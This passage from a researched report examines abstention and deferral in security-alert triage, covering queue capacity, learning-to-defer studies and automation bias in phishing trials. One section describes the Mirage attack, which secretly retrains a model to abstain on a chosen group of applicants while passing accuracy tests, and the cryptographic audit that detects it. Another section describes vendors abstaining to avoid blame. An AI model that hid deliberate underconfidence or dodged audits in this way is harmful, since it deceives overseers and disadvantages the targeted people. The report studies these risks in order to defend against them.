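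The company's main claim, that its software and human analysts agreed 99.7% of the time, has the same problem. A disagreement rate of 0.3% is about 38 alerts out of 12,600, or 415 out of 138,475. Agreement is also different from accuracy, because the analysts can be wrong. Vendors sometimes treat the two as the same. In a footnote to a press release, CrowdStrike (2025) defines the "accuracy" of its triage agent as the rate at which it matched its own analysts' decisions.

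All of these figures come from vendors. Stellar Cyber calls its study independent, but the numbers come from customers' end-of-trial reports. CrowdStrike's later results, described earlier, are easier to use because they show how often high-confidence verdicts were right and what share of real threats and false alarms received one. A buyer would also want to know how many alerts were submitted, how many got each verdict, and what happened to the rest.

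### Abstaining to avoid blame

A vendor whose contract penalises wrong verdicts but not abstentions can improve its record by abstaining more. In the earlier example with 1,000 files, the last increase in the threshold more than halved the error rate but left the customer's staff with another 250 files to review. If one of those files later causes a breach, the vendor can point out that its software never called the file safe.

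People do this too, like the analysts who passed needless alarms to customers to be safe. A contract could discourage it in software by charging the vendor the price of a review for each abstention, or by requiring that errors be measured at a fixed coverage. The SOC could also plant cases that any competent analyst would solve, since frequent abstentions on those would be hard to justify as caution.

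### Unequal abstention across groups

Withholding low-confidence verdicts usually raises average accuracy, but it can also harm one group by widening the accuracy gap between groups, as Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. According to a survey that summarises their work, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), this happens when a model has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that held in the training data but has no real connection to the answer.

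For example, a login detector might have learned to treat logins from foreign addresses as theft, because most foreign logins in its training data were thefts. It would then be confident even when it wrongly flagged contractors who work abroad. The figures below are invented.

| | Office staff | Contractors abroad | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors when the detector decides every login | 36 (4%) | 20 (20%) | 56 (5.6%) |
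| Logins withheld | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Errors among the logins it still decides | 6 of 750 (0.8%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 18 of 800 (2.3%) |

Abstention more than halves the overall error rate but makes the detector less accurate for contractors, because the detector withholds mostly correct verdicts on them and still issues the confident errors. Contractors are also three times as likely as office staff to have the verdict on a login withheld and to have to wait for a person to decide.

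Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well if the model is equally accurate for each group before it starts abstaining. The survey describes one training method they used to even out accuracy, which concentrates on the group with the worst results. They left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work. A SOC could at least report error rates and abstention rates separately for contractors, remote staff and foreign offices.

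### Deliberate uncertainty

Outside attackers can provoke abstention, and a system's owner can also build it in deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels them "uncertain" and puts them through a review so demanding that many give up. Regulators see few rejections, so they have less reason to suspect discrimination.

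The paper's attack, Mirage, retrains a model to be less confident about a chosen group while still picking the right label. The training rewards correct labels as usual for everyone else, but for the chosen group it rewards an almost even split between the labels, with a small lean towards the right one. With two labels and a lean of 0.1, the model learns to assign 55% to the right label and 45% to the wrong one. An accuracy test won't reveal the change, but a system that requires 80% confidence will abstain on the whole group.

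Rabanser and colleagues tried this on five datasets. On one set of loan records, they targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset. None of the tests involved security software, but a company that sells both triage software and analysts' time would have a motive to do this, because it would earn more if its software were unsure more often.

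Mirage measurably worsens the model's calibration. In the loan test, the model learned to give the targeted applicants about 60% confidence, although it was right about 94% of the time. The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, checks for such gaps. The auditor supplies cases with known answers, sorts the model's verdicts into bands by confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each band. Mirage raised the average gap from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on the loan records and from 6.6 to 18.2 on a set of photographs.

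A dishonest owner might run a different model during the audit or make up the scores. To prevent this, the owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to one model, which fixes the model without revealing it. The owner then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that it produced the scores. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every band is below the agreed limit.

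The proofs took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model but about 333 seconds for an image model. At those rates, a 1,000-case audit would take seven minutes for the loan model and nearly four days for the image model. Language models are generally far larger than that image model, so auditing a triage agent this way would probably be impractical for now.

The audit also works only if the auditor's reference set includes enough cases from the targeted group. In tests, Mirage became harder to detect as the number of such cases fell. Models often become miscalibrated by accident, so a failed audit does not prove dishonesty. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. The audit would also miss an owner who leaves the model unchanged but requires more confidence for one group than for another. The auditor would need each group's confidence threshold and abstention rate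 to detect this.

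## What does abstention do to the human review queue?

Each case that a system defers takes reviewers' time away from other cases. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and has 20 analysts, who each review six alerts an hour for six hours. Together they can review 720 alerts, so the triage system can send them at most 7.2% of alerts. Confident findings of malice also count towards this limit. If the system escalates 100 of those, it can send only 620 inconclusive cases.

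Some of the agents described earlier would need far more review capacity. Every model in Eilertsen and colleagues' web-server test abstained in at least 10% of its runs on the quiet logs. A system that abstained on 10% of all alerts would send 1,000 cases a day to reviewers here. The backlog would grow by 280 cases a day and reach nearly two days' work after five days.

### Waiting times near full load

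Queues become slow before they reach their limit, because cases arrive unevenly and an analyst can't store up a quiet half-hour for the next rush. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random moments, and review times vary randomly around an average. The load is the share of the reviewer's capacity that the cases use up. The average time between a case's arrival and the reviewer's decision is then:

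mean time to a decision = average review time / (1 − load)

At 80% load this is five review times, and at 95% it is 20. The table applies the formula to the 20 analysts, with ten minutes per review. The last column uses the standard extension of the model to a team that shares one queue.

| Load | Cases sent to analysts per day | Share of all alerts | Mean time to a decision, separate queues | Mean time to a decision, one shared queue |
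|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 3.6% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 576 | 5.8% | 50 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 95% | 684 | 6.8% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 713 | 7.1% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 57 minutes |

If each analyst has a separate queue, deferring one more alert in every 100 raises the load from about 80% to 95% and quadruples the time to a decision. A shared queue is much faster because a case waits only when all 20 analysts are busy. But the separate-queue column still applies to deferred cases that need a particular analyst, such as payroll cases when only one analyst understands the payroll system.

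These are long-run averages for a steady flow of alerts during working hours. Real alerts come in bursts, and a case that arrives at 02:40 may wait until morning even when the load is light.

The cost rules described earlier gave each review a fixed cost. In a busy queue, that cost should also include the delay each case causes for the cases behind it. In the one-reviewer model, an extra case adds 1/(1 − load)² review times to the total time all cases spend waiting and under review. That is 25 review times at 80% load and 400 at 95%. Of those 400, the extra case itself accounts for only 20, and the other 380 are delay to other cases. A deferral that is justified when the queue is quiet may therefore not be justified when it is busy.

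### A harder queue with few attacks

Ten minutes is probably too short for the cases that are hard for a system. The 20 analysts have 7,200 minutes a day between them. If a deferred case takes 25 minutes, they can review 288, or 2.9% of all alerts. At 45 minutes, Prophet Security's median for a thorough investigation, they can review 160, or 1.6%. A SOC that measures review times on ordinary alerts before it installs a triage system will overestimate how many deferred cases its staff can handle, and probably how accurate they will be.

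The share of attacks in the queue also differs from the share among the original alerts. It rises when the system closes obviously benign alerts. If the system acts on obvious attacks itself, for example by locking accounts, it lowers the share and removes the attacks that analysts would have found most easily.

Either way, attacks usually stay rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy, which here means overlooking that when attacks are rare enough, even a highly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. At one attack per 10,000 alerts, the SOC in the example faces one attack a day. Even if the system sends every attack to a full review queue, only one in 720 reviews concerns an attack. An analyst who reviews 36 cases a day sees an attack about once every 20 working days.

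People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested this with a simulated clerical job in which participants handled 300 emails involving sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. Under that pattern, accuracy would drop about as much when the rate fell from 2% to 1% as when it fell from 20% to 10%.

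The participants were doing office work, not triage, and those at the lowest attack rate saw only three attacks each. That rate is about seven times the rate in the example queue. It would be unsafe to extend the curve to the queue's rate, but analysts are unlikely to become more alert as attacks become even rarer.

Sawyer and Hancock call the problem a "prevalence paradox", in which the human operator becomes more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. Abstention can partly offset this. In the example, attacks are 14 times as common in the queue as among all alerts. A SOC could raise the rate further by planting attacks, which it may need to do anyway to measure its analysts' errors. Planting seven a day would raise the rate to about 1% and use 1% of review capacity. But this might not help analysts detect real attacks, because they may learn to recognise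 the planted ones.

### Deferral rules with a workload limit

The basic learning-to-defer rule assigns each case separately to whoever is most likely to be right. If one analyst is better than the software and all her colleagues on every case, the rule sends her everything. Giving her overflow to the next-best person keeps her workload manageable but can waste her time on cases that others could handle.

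Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana would be right 95% of the time on case 1 and 94% on case 2, while Ben would be right 90% of the time on case 1 and 60% on case 2. If case 1 arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets case 2, and they can expect 1.55 correct decisions between them. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.84.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, by Alves and colleagues, describes a method called DeCCaF that makes such swaps across a whole batch of fraud alerts. One model estimates the probability of fraud. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, using past cases that each had only one reviewer. A solver then looks for the best assignment within each person's quota. Managers can change the quotas daily without retraining the models, whereas a fixed penalty for consulting each expert doesn't adjust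 when someone is on holiday.

The tests used synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, and 1.1% of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The table shows one of six settings, in which a missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.06. Its costs are per 100 flagged applications.

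| Who decides the flagged applications | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody; the bank rejects them all | 4.79 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned one case at a time | 3.63 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4%. It significantly outperformed the one-at-a-time method in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. That was one of two settings in which false alarms were assigned a very low cost and the model ranked the analysts' chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would.

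The experiment provides little evidence about how much work a system should keep from people. The classifier and each analyst received about a tenth of the flagged cases, so people handled about 90% of them. The researchers also used a formula to generate the simulated analysts' errors and made sure that each analyst's decisions cost less on average than rejecting every flagged application, so the analysts' value to the team was partly assumed.

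The paper also raises two problems that a SOC would face. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together, as Mozannar and Sontag do, can leave the classifier inaccurate on the cases it defers. If the queue fills up and the software has to decide those cases, it will perform worst on them. Intelligent assignment can give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy then falls. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare them fairly.

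### Security alerts and simulated analysts

Jalalvand and colleagues developed L2DHF for ranking security alerts. Four classifiers first assign each alert one of five severity levels, from normal to critical. A second model then accepts that level or defers the alert to an analyst, and it learns from the analyst's answers. The model gains 9 points for deferring a critical alert that had the wrong level, and 1 point for deferring a mislabelled normal alert. It loses 5 points for deferring an alert that had the right level. On immediate reward alone, deferring a critical alert gains points on average when the chance of a wrong level exceeds 36%. For a normal alert, that chance has to exceed 83%.

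The simulation covered 12 weeks and averaged 400 alerts an hour. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. A normal alert took one minute to review and a critical one took four and a half minutes, so the analyst could check at most 48 normal alerts or ten critical ones an hour. Once the time ran out, the remaining alerts kept the level the classifiers had given them.

On UNSW-NB15, the network-traffic dataset used in Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, L2DHF reached 99.7% of critical alerts before the time ran out, and 97.7% of those ended up with the right level, compared with 84.1% for the classifiers alone. The paper also reports 37% fewer deferrals. On a second dataset, CICIDS2017, the analyst had far too little time. The table compares L2DHF with a simpler rule that defers an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agree. The last two rows are estimates that combine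 the paper's figures for alerts reached and not reached.

| CICIDS2017 | Classifiers alone | Agreement rule | L2DHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical alerts reached in time | n/a | 81% | 63% |
| Correct level, critical alerts reached | n/a | 60% | 100% |
| Correct level, all critical alerts | 62% | About 60% | About 86% |
| Correct level, all alerts | 93% | About 96% | About 93% |

The abstract reports a gain of 60% to 67% on critical alerts, but this counts only the critical alerts that L2DHF reached. When the rest are included, the improvement is still large, from about 60% to 86%. Across all alerts, however, the agreement rule did better because it processed far more of them and corrected many false alarms. A SOC worried about missing attacks would probably still prefer L2DHF.

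L2DHF only partly accounts for capacity. The time limit stops reviews, but the deferral model doesn't receive the remaining time or the queue length as an input, so it can't become more selective as time runs out. The system also processes alerts in order of the severity the classifiers assigned, so a critical alert misclassified as normal goes to the back of the queue, where the analyst is least likely to reach it.

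*A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with a further stage for deferred cases that the analyst can't resolve either. In this stage, the analyst and an AI assistant investigate together. The researchers tested the framework on KDDCup99, a network-traffic collection from 1999. Their split of the data included 284,257 samples of attack types that the classifier knew, 5,012 of types that only the simulated analyst could recognise, and 107,474 of types that neither knew.

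Deferral alone raised the F1 score only from 33.4% to at most 35.2%, because the analyst could recognise fewer than one in 20 of the samples unfamiliar to the classifier. The joint investigation raised it to 96.2%, but this assumes that the analyst and assistant solved every case they discussed. If they solved half, the score was 65.7%.

Tariq and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the assistant and three analysts with different amounts of experience. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 85.7%. Each rate is based on only seven attack samples, and a recommendation to be cautious earned half a point even though every sample was an attack. The design they describe sets no limit on workload. A perfect deferral rule would send all 112,486 unfamiliar samples to people, which would take the 20 analysts in the earlier example about 156 days.

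No human analyst reviewed a case in any of these three studies. L2DHF's simulated analyst was always right and never tired, so its results show only how well the software chose cases for a perfect reviewer. Ndichu and colleagues find the same gap in the wider literature, where only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey include evidence from real SOC operations.

### Filling the queue on purpose

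An attacker can exploit a limited queue by creating activity that is hard to classify, even if that activity doesn't pass as benign or achieve anything. Suppose the 20 analysts receive 576 cases on a normal day, which is 80% of their capacity. Another 150 ambiguous cases would overload them, although the total number of alerts would rise by only 1.5%. A real intrusion could then wait in the backlog. The extra cases would also make attacks a smaller share of what the analysts see. Sawyer and Hancock discuss deliberately creating such conditions to attack the human operator instead of the software.

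Attackers can target the deferral rule itself. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* develops a framework for attacking and defending systems that learn to defer.

Grouping related alerts is the easiest way to reduce the extra review work. If the 150 extra alerts share an address or an account, an analyst can review them as one case. But a broad group can hide an alert that matters. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) warns that grouping too aggressively can make a SOC miss real attacks, and that the alerts left after grouping often far exceed the number it can investigate.

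L2DHF uses a narrower form of grouping. It stores alerts that the analyst has checked and applies the severity the analyst assigned to later alerts with matching features. This saves repeated reviews, but one wrong "normal" from the analyst would clear every later alert that matches. The published simulation couldn't reveal this danger because its analyst made no mistakes.

Quotas limit how many reviews any one source can use. A SOC might let a single detection rule or customer take no more than 10% of the day's 720 reviews, so a flood from one source would leave at least 648 for the others. An attacker who knows the quota could hide an intrusion behind a flood from the same source, but reviewing a random sample of the overflow makes that riskier for the attacker. A fixed order of review would also let an attacker learn which alerts never get read. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* avoids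 this by treating the choice of alerts as a game in which attacker and defender each learn a near-best response to the other's randomised strategy.

Ordering the queue by how much expected harm a review would prevent is better than ordering it by arrival time or by probability of attack. With the costs from the Lisbon login and a perfect reviewer, a login with a 95% chance of being a thief's should not be in the queue, because locking the account has an expected cost of only 0.5, while a review costs 1. For a login with a 1% chance, the better automatic choice has an expected cost of 9.9, so a review saves 8.9. A production server with a 10% chance of compromise should come first if a needless shutdown costs 200 and a missed attack 1,000. The better automatic choice then has an expected cost of 100, so a review saves 99.

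To compare such orderings, Ndichu and colleagues recommend scoring only the top of the list, down to the number of alerts analysts can review in a day. They also recommend comparing each method with simple ordering by severity.

However a SOC orders its queue, some cases will be at the bottom, and it has to decide in advance what happens to them. It can raise the review cost in the cost rule as the queue fills, so that the system abstains less. In the Lisbon example, raising this cost from 1 to 5 narrows the abstention band from 0.001–0.9 to 0.005–0.5. This keeps the queue moving, but it also gives an attacker who floods the queue part of what they wanted, because the system now closes logins without review when they have up to a 0.5% chance of being a thief's. Temporary restrictions are safer when a missed attack would do great damage.

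### Protection or returned work?

Supporters of abstention argue that it prevents missed attacks, while critics object that it gives analysts back the work that the SOC bought automation to remove. The objection is strongest for a small SOC that already investigates every alert. Suppose its analysts spend 75 hours a day on 100 alerts, and a triage system decides 70 of them and defers 30. If the deferred alerts are the hard ones and take 90 minutes each, the analysts still have 45 hours of work, so the system reduces their workload by only 40% even though it decides 70% of the alerts.

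Analysts at the larger SOC in the earlier example can read at most 720 of its 10,000 alerts, so abstention changes which alerts they read. If they pick 720 at random and miss 17% of the attacks they read, they find the day's one attack on about 6% of days. Suppose instead that they read the 720 alerts the system defers, and that these include the attack on four days out of five. Even if they miss 40% of attacks among these harder cases, they find it on 48% of days. These rates are invented, but the gap is wide enough that abstention would still be worthwhile with a considerably worse system.

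That benefit depends on the deferred cases containing more attacks than the alerts analysts would otherwise have read. In ALERT-BENCH, alerts that agents dismissed after empty searches were about as likely to be attacks as the average alert in the sample. Deferring them would be reasonable if analysts had spare time. If the queue were full, deferring them would find no more attacks than picking the same number of alerts at random, unless the system had a better way of choosing among them.

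## How does a confident verdict change an analyst's judgement?

An analyst who opens a case often sees the system's verdict before the evidence. When the verdict is wrong, the review helps only if the analyst notices the error. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output while neglecting evidence against it, makes the analyst less likely to notice. To measure the effect, researchers need to know how well analysts judge similar cases without seeing a verdict.

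### Analysts without AI help

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six real cases from the analysts' own SOC, of which four were false alarms and two were real threats. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and no AI. They had to label each case "true positive" or "false positive" and explain why.

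The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), with three skipped cases counted as wrong. But only 22 answers (31%) gave both the right classification and a correct explanation. In one case, developers' ordinary work had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts classified it correctly, but only one gave the right reason. In another case, an analyst gave the explanation "action was prevented, it is OK".

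Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition, though they accept that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly. Analysts also often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's database of devices. So when a person calls a case unclear, the evidence may exist but be hard to find in five minutes.

Twelve people in one SOC can't establish a general error rate, but figures are broadly similar for the control group in Microsoft's phishing trial and in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents. *SIR-Bench* gives typical ranges for second-tier analysts, but attributes them only to "SOC operational data".

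| Analysts without AI help | Attacks recognised | Benign cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Moosmann and colleagues, 12 analysts | 79% | 85% |
| Bono, control group | About 82% | 65% |
| *SIR-Bench*, typical second-tier analysts | 85–90% | 70–80% |

On these figures, an unaided analyst misses between 10% and 20% of attacks. Few of the analysts in the first study could say why they were right, so they might also find it hard to dispute a verdict that software explains fluently. This is a guess, because nobody in that study used AI.

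### Microsoft's trial

Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts for the trial. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. They had to call each email malicious or non-malicious, and could not abstain or go back. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The informed group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
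- The blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the informed group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. In each queue, he reversed the agent's verdict on one malicious email and one harmless one. He also replaced each explanation with one from a similar email of the opposite kind. An attack that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

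Each queue then had five emails with a malicious verdict, four of them correct, and 20 with a benign verdict, 19 of them correct. Bono accurately told the informed group that malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and benign ones about 95%. The table shows how often people got each kind of email wrong.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Informed group wrong | Control group wrong (no verdict shown) | Significant difference? |
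|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 12% | 18% | No |
| Harmless | Benign | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | No |
| Attack | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% | Yes |

When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, 46% of the informed analysts missed it, compared with 17% of the controls. Correct benign verdicts cut false alarms from 35% to 14%.

Wrong malicious verdicts raised the error rate by six points, which was not a significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, and adds that the informed group spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the controls did. But the trial can't rule out a large effect on errors. It had about 50 people in each group and one wrongly flagged email per person, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more.

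The extra time may also be due to the order of the emails. The informed group saw most of its malicious emails at the start, when people may work more slowly because the task is new. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the order. The paper doesn't give the blind group's times or its error rates on the planted emails.

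The informed analysts seem to have wanted stronger evidence before they contradicted a benign verdict from the agent. When they saw one, they raised 60% fewer false alarms on harmless emails but caught only 35% fewer planted errors. If they had ignored the evidence in some share of cases and agreed automatically, both would have fallen by the same proportion.

The rewards made it sensible to agree with a benign verdict. Recognising an attack earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless email, so flagging an email was worthwhile only if it had at least a 20% chance of being malicious. An email with a benign verdict started with a 5% chance. Controls flagged 83% of these attacks and 35% of harmless emails, so finding an email as suspicious as they did would raise that chance only to about 11%. Pay also depended on speed, which gave people another reason to agree.

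Over a whole queue, the benign verdicts prevented about four false alarms per informed analyst and caused about 0.29 extra missed attacks, or 14 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is a hundred times as bad, as in the Lisbon example.

### Is it worth rereading benign verdicts?

Bono used the trial data to estimate the effect of closing emails judged benign without an analyst reading them, as Microsoft's agent does. On the original collection, where 12% of emails were malicious and the agent made no errors, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. With 20% malicious emails and the planted error rates, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, he attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

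With the planted error rates, this arrangement would catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience. Bono argues that rereading benign verdicts takes a lot of time but adds little protection, because analysts tend to agree with them.

But the trial also suggests that people agree because they have seen the verdict. If so, a confident benign label makes people scrutinise an email less when the software has missed an attack, and the remedy may be to hide the label from the second reader. The table shows the estimated effect of each policy on a queue of 25 emails containing five attacks. It combines the informed group's results on emails labelled malicious with each group's results on the 20 labelled benign.

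| Treatment of the 20 emails labelled benign | Attacks caught, out of 5 | False alarms among the 20 | Time spent on the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unread | 3.5 | 0 | None |
| Reread them with the label shown | 4.1 | 2.7 | About 36 minutes |
| Reread them with the label hidden | 4.4 | 6.7 | About 48 minutes |

(The paper gives its times in seconds, but nobody could judge 25 emails in 50 seconds, so the table treats them as minutes.)

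Rereading with the label shown would raise the share of attacks caught from 70% to 81%, and rereading with it hidden would raise the share to 87%. Either way, each extra attack found would take about an hour of an analyst's time. That seems worthwhile for a serious phishing attack, so Bono's conclusion is too strong for an agent that gets one benign verdict in 20 wrong. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, each extra attack would take around 50 hours to find, and his argument would be much more convincing. A SOC could estimate how often its agent's benign verdicts are wrong by having analysts recheck a random sample of closed emails without seeing the verdicts.

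The estimate for hidden labels is probably optimistic, because the agent had originally recognised every attack behind the planted errors. Attacks that the agent fails to recognise may be harder for people too. If so, an analyst working without the label would miss more than 17% of them.

Bono's productivity formula, which calculates attacks found per minute, includes the share of the agent's malicious verdicts that are right but not the share of attacks it catches. An agent that dismissed half of all attacks would therefore score as well as one that dismissed none, as long as its malicious verdicts were equally accurate and analysts had enough of them to read.

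*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decided which alerts analysts should see. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. The share of attacks with an alert in the analysts' queue fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

Benign verdicts can also rest on less evidence than malicious ones. Three of the other four methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested also had the gap in productive searches that ReAct showed in ALERT-BENCH.

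Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, although he reports the unfavourable result in full. Each person saw only one planted error of each kind, so the trial doesn't show whether analysts become more careful after they catch a mistake by the agent, or less careful after months without one. He excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, and says this did not change the overall findings. Neither the agent nor the analysts could answer "inconclusive", so the trial can't show whether an admission of doubt would have helped more people catch the planted attack.

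### Wrong advice in other experiments

Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answers.

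On the easier images, where people could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

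Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

The cadets' lower rate is encouraging for professionals, but the experiment doesn't show that training caused it, because the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas Microsoft's informed group saw the verdict from the start. Committing to an answer first may make people harder to mislead.

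The two experiments also measured partly different errors. Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. They could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An analyst who lets an attack through after a benign verdict makes an error closer to omission, so the West Point result provides little evidence about the most worrying finding in Microsoft's trial.

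Paid professionals can accept bad security advice too. In *Exploring the impact of intervention methods on developers security behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, an AI assistant suggested MD5, an insecure method. The researchers found that the developers highly trusted the AI's code even when it was insecure.

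Studies of people without security training have found similar effects. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) gave 489 online participants either generic tips on phishing or advice about the particular email. The specific advice worked better, but inaccuracies in it could make people worse at detecting attacks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that definite answers from a language model could improve non-experts' accuracy on phishing and intrusion detection, but could also amplify their errors when the model was wrong.

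Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students working unaided with 10 who could use any language model. The students with AI did better on phishing emails. In a harder task, students matched four defences to four threats. All those with AI paired redundancy (keeping spare copies of systems) with ransomware, and deception technology with long-running targeted attacks. Only 55% of the unaided students made each pairing.

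*LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports that the AI users sometimes followed wrong suggestions on this task. The evidence for that is weak. The paper's text says they often matched redundancy to the wrong threats, but its chart shows all of them choosing ransomware, which the text calls a suitable match. The finding that their answers became alike is more reliable. If two analysts consult the same model, the second opinion may add little to the first.

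*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. A product that attaches a verdict to every case gives analysts less chance to form their own view.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews evidence from aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It lists giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible mitigation. Bono did this by telling the informed group how often each kind of verdict was right, but that group still missed far more of the wrongly cleared attacks than the controls did.

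Accurate expectations of a system that is usually right may even add to the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In Microsoft's trial, analysts most clearly failed to catch errors in the benign verdicts, which were the more accurate kind.

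## Do people trust a system that admits uncertainty?

Admitting uncertainty can lower people's trust in a system and still improve their decisions. Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, with a questionnaire. They measure reliance, which is a behaviour, by counting how often people follow the system's output. Trust and reliance often differ, since an analyst with a long queue may follow a tool she distrusts, and another may rate a tool highly and still check everything it produces.

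Whether less reliance is good depends on how accurate the tool is and which outputs people stop following. Suppose a tool gives verdicts on 100 alerts, and analysts are right 75% of the time when they judge alerts themselves. At first they follow every verdict. The tool then starts marking 40 verdicts as doubtful, and the analysts judge those 40 alerts themselves and follow the other 60 verdicts. In the third column of the table, the marks cover 25 of the 30 errors a weaker tool makes and 8 of the 10 a better tool makes.

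| Tool's accuracy | Correct decisions, every verdict followed | Correct decisions, marks on most of the errors | Correct decisions, marks placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 85 | 72 |
| 90% | 90 | 88 | 84 |

When the weaker tool marks alerts as doubtful, the analysts rely on it less and make up to 15 more correct decisions. With the better tool, even well-placed marks lead to two fewer correct decisions, because the tool is right on 32 of the 40 doubtful alerts and the analysts are right on only 30. A study therefore has to count over-reliance (following a wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one) separately, since a trust score or an overall rate of agreement shows neither.

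Reliance on an inconclusive verdict is harder to measure than reliance on a definite one, because the analyst has no answer to follow. An analyst relies on an inconclusive verdict by investigating the case instead of closing it unread, so researchers need to record what she looked at as well as what she decided.

### Use without trust

Security practitioners often use language models that they don't trust. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about language models in SOC work from cybersecurity forums on Reddit. Of the 58 opinions on reliability, 55 were negative. Yet among posts about adoption, the share that described active use rose from 27% in the eleven months ending in September 2024 to 58% in the next eleven, although the earlier figure is based on only 26 posts.

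Earlier studies reported that doubts about reliability kept AI out of security operations centres (SOCs). In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 25 practitioners from 17 organisations had similar doubts but were keen to adopt language models anyway, and many said that competitive pressure left them little choice. How widely SOCs use a tool is therefore poor evidence of how much their analysts trust it.

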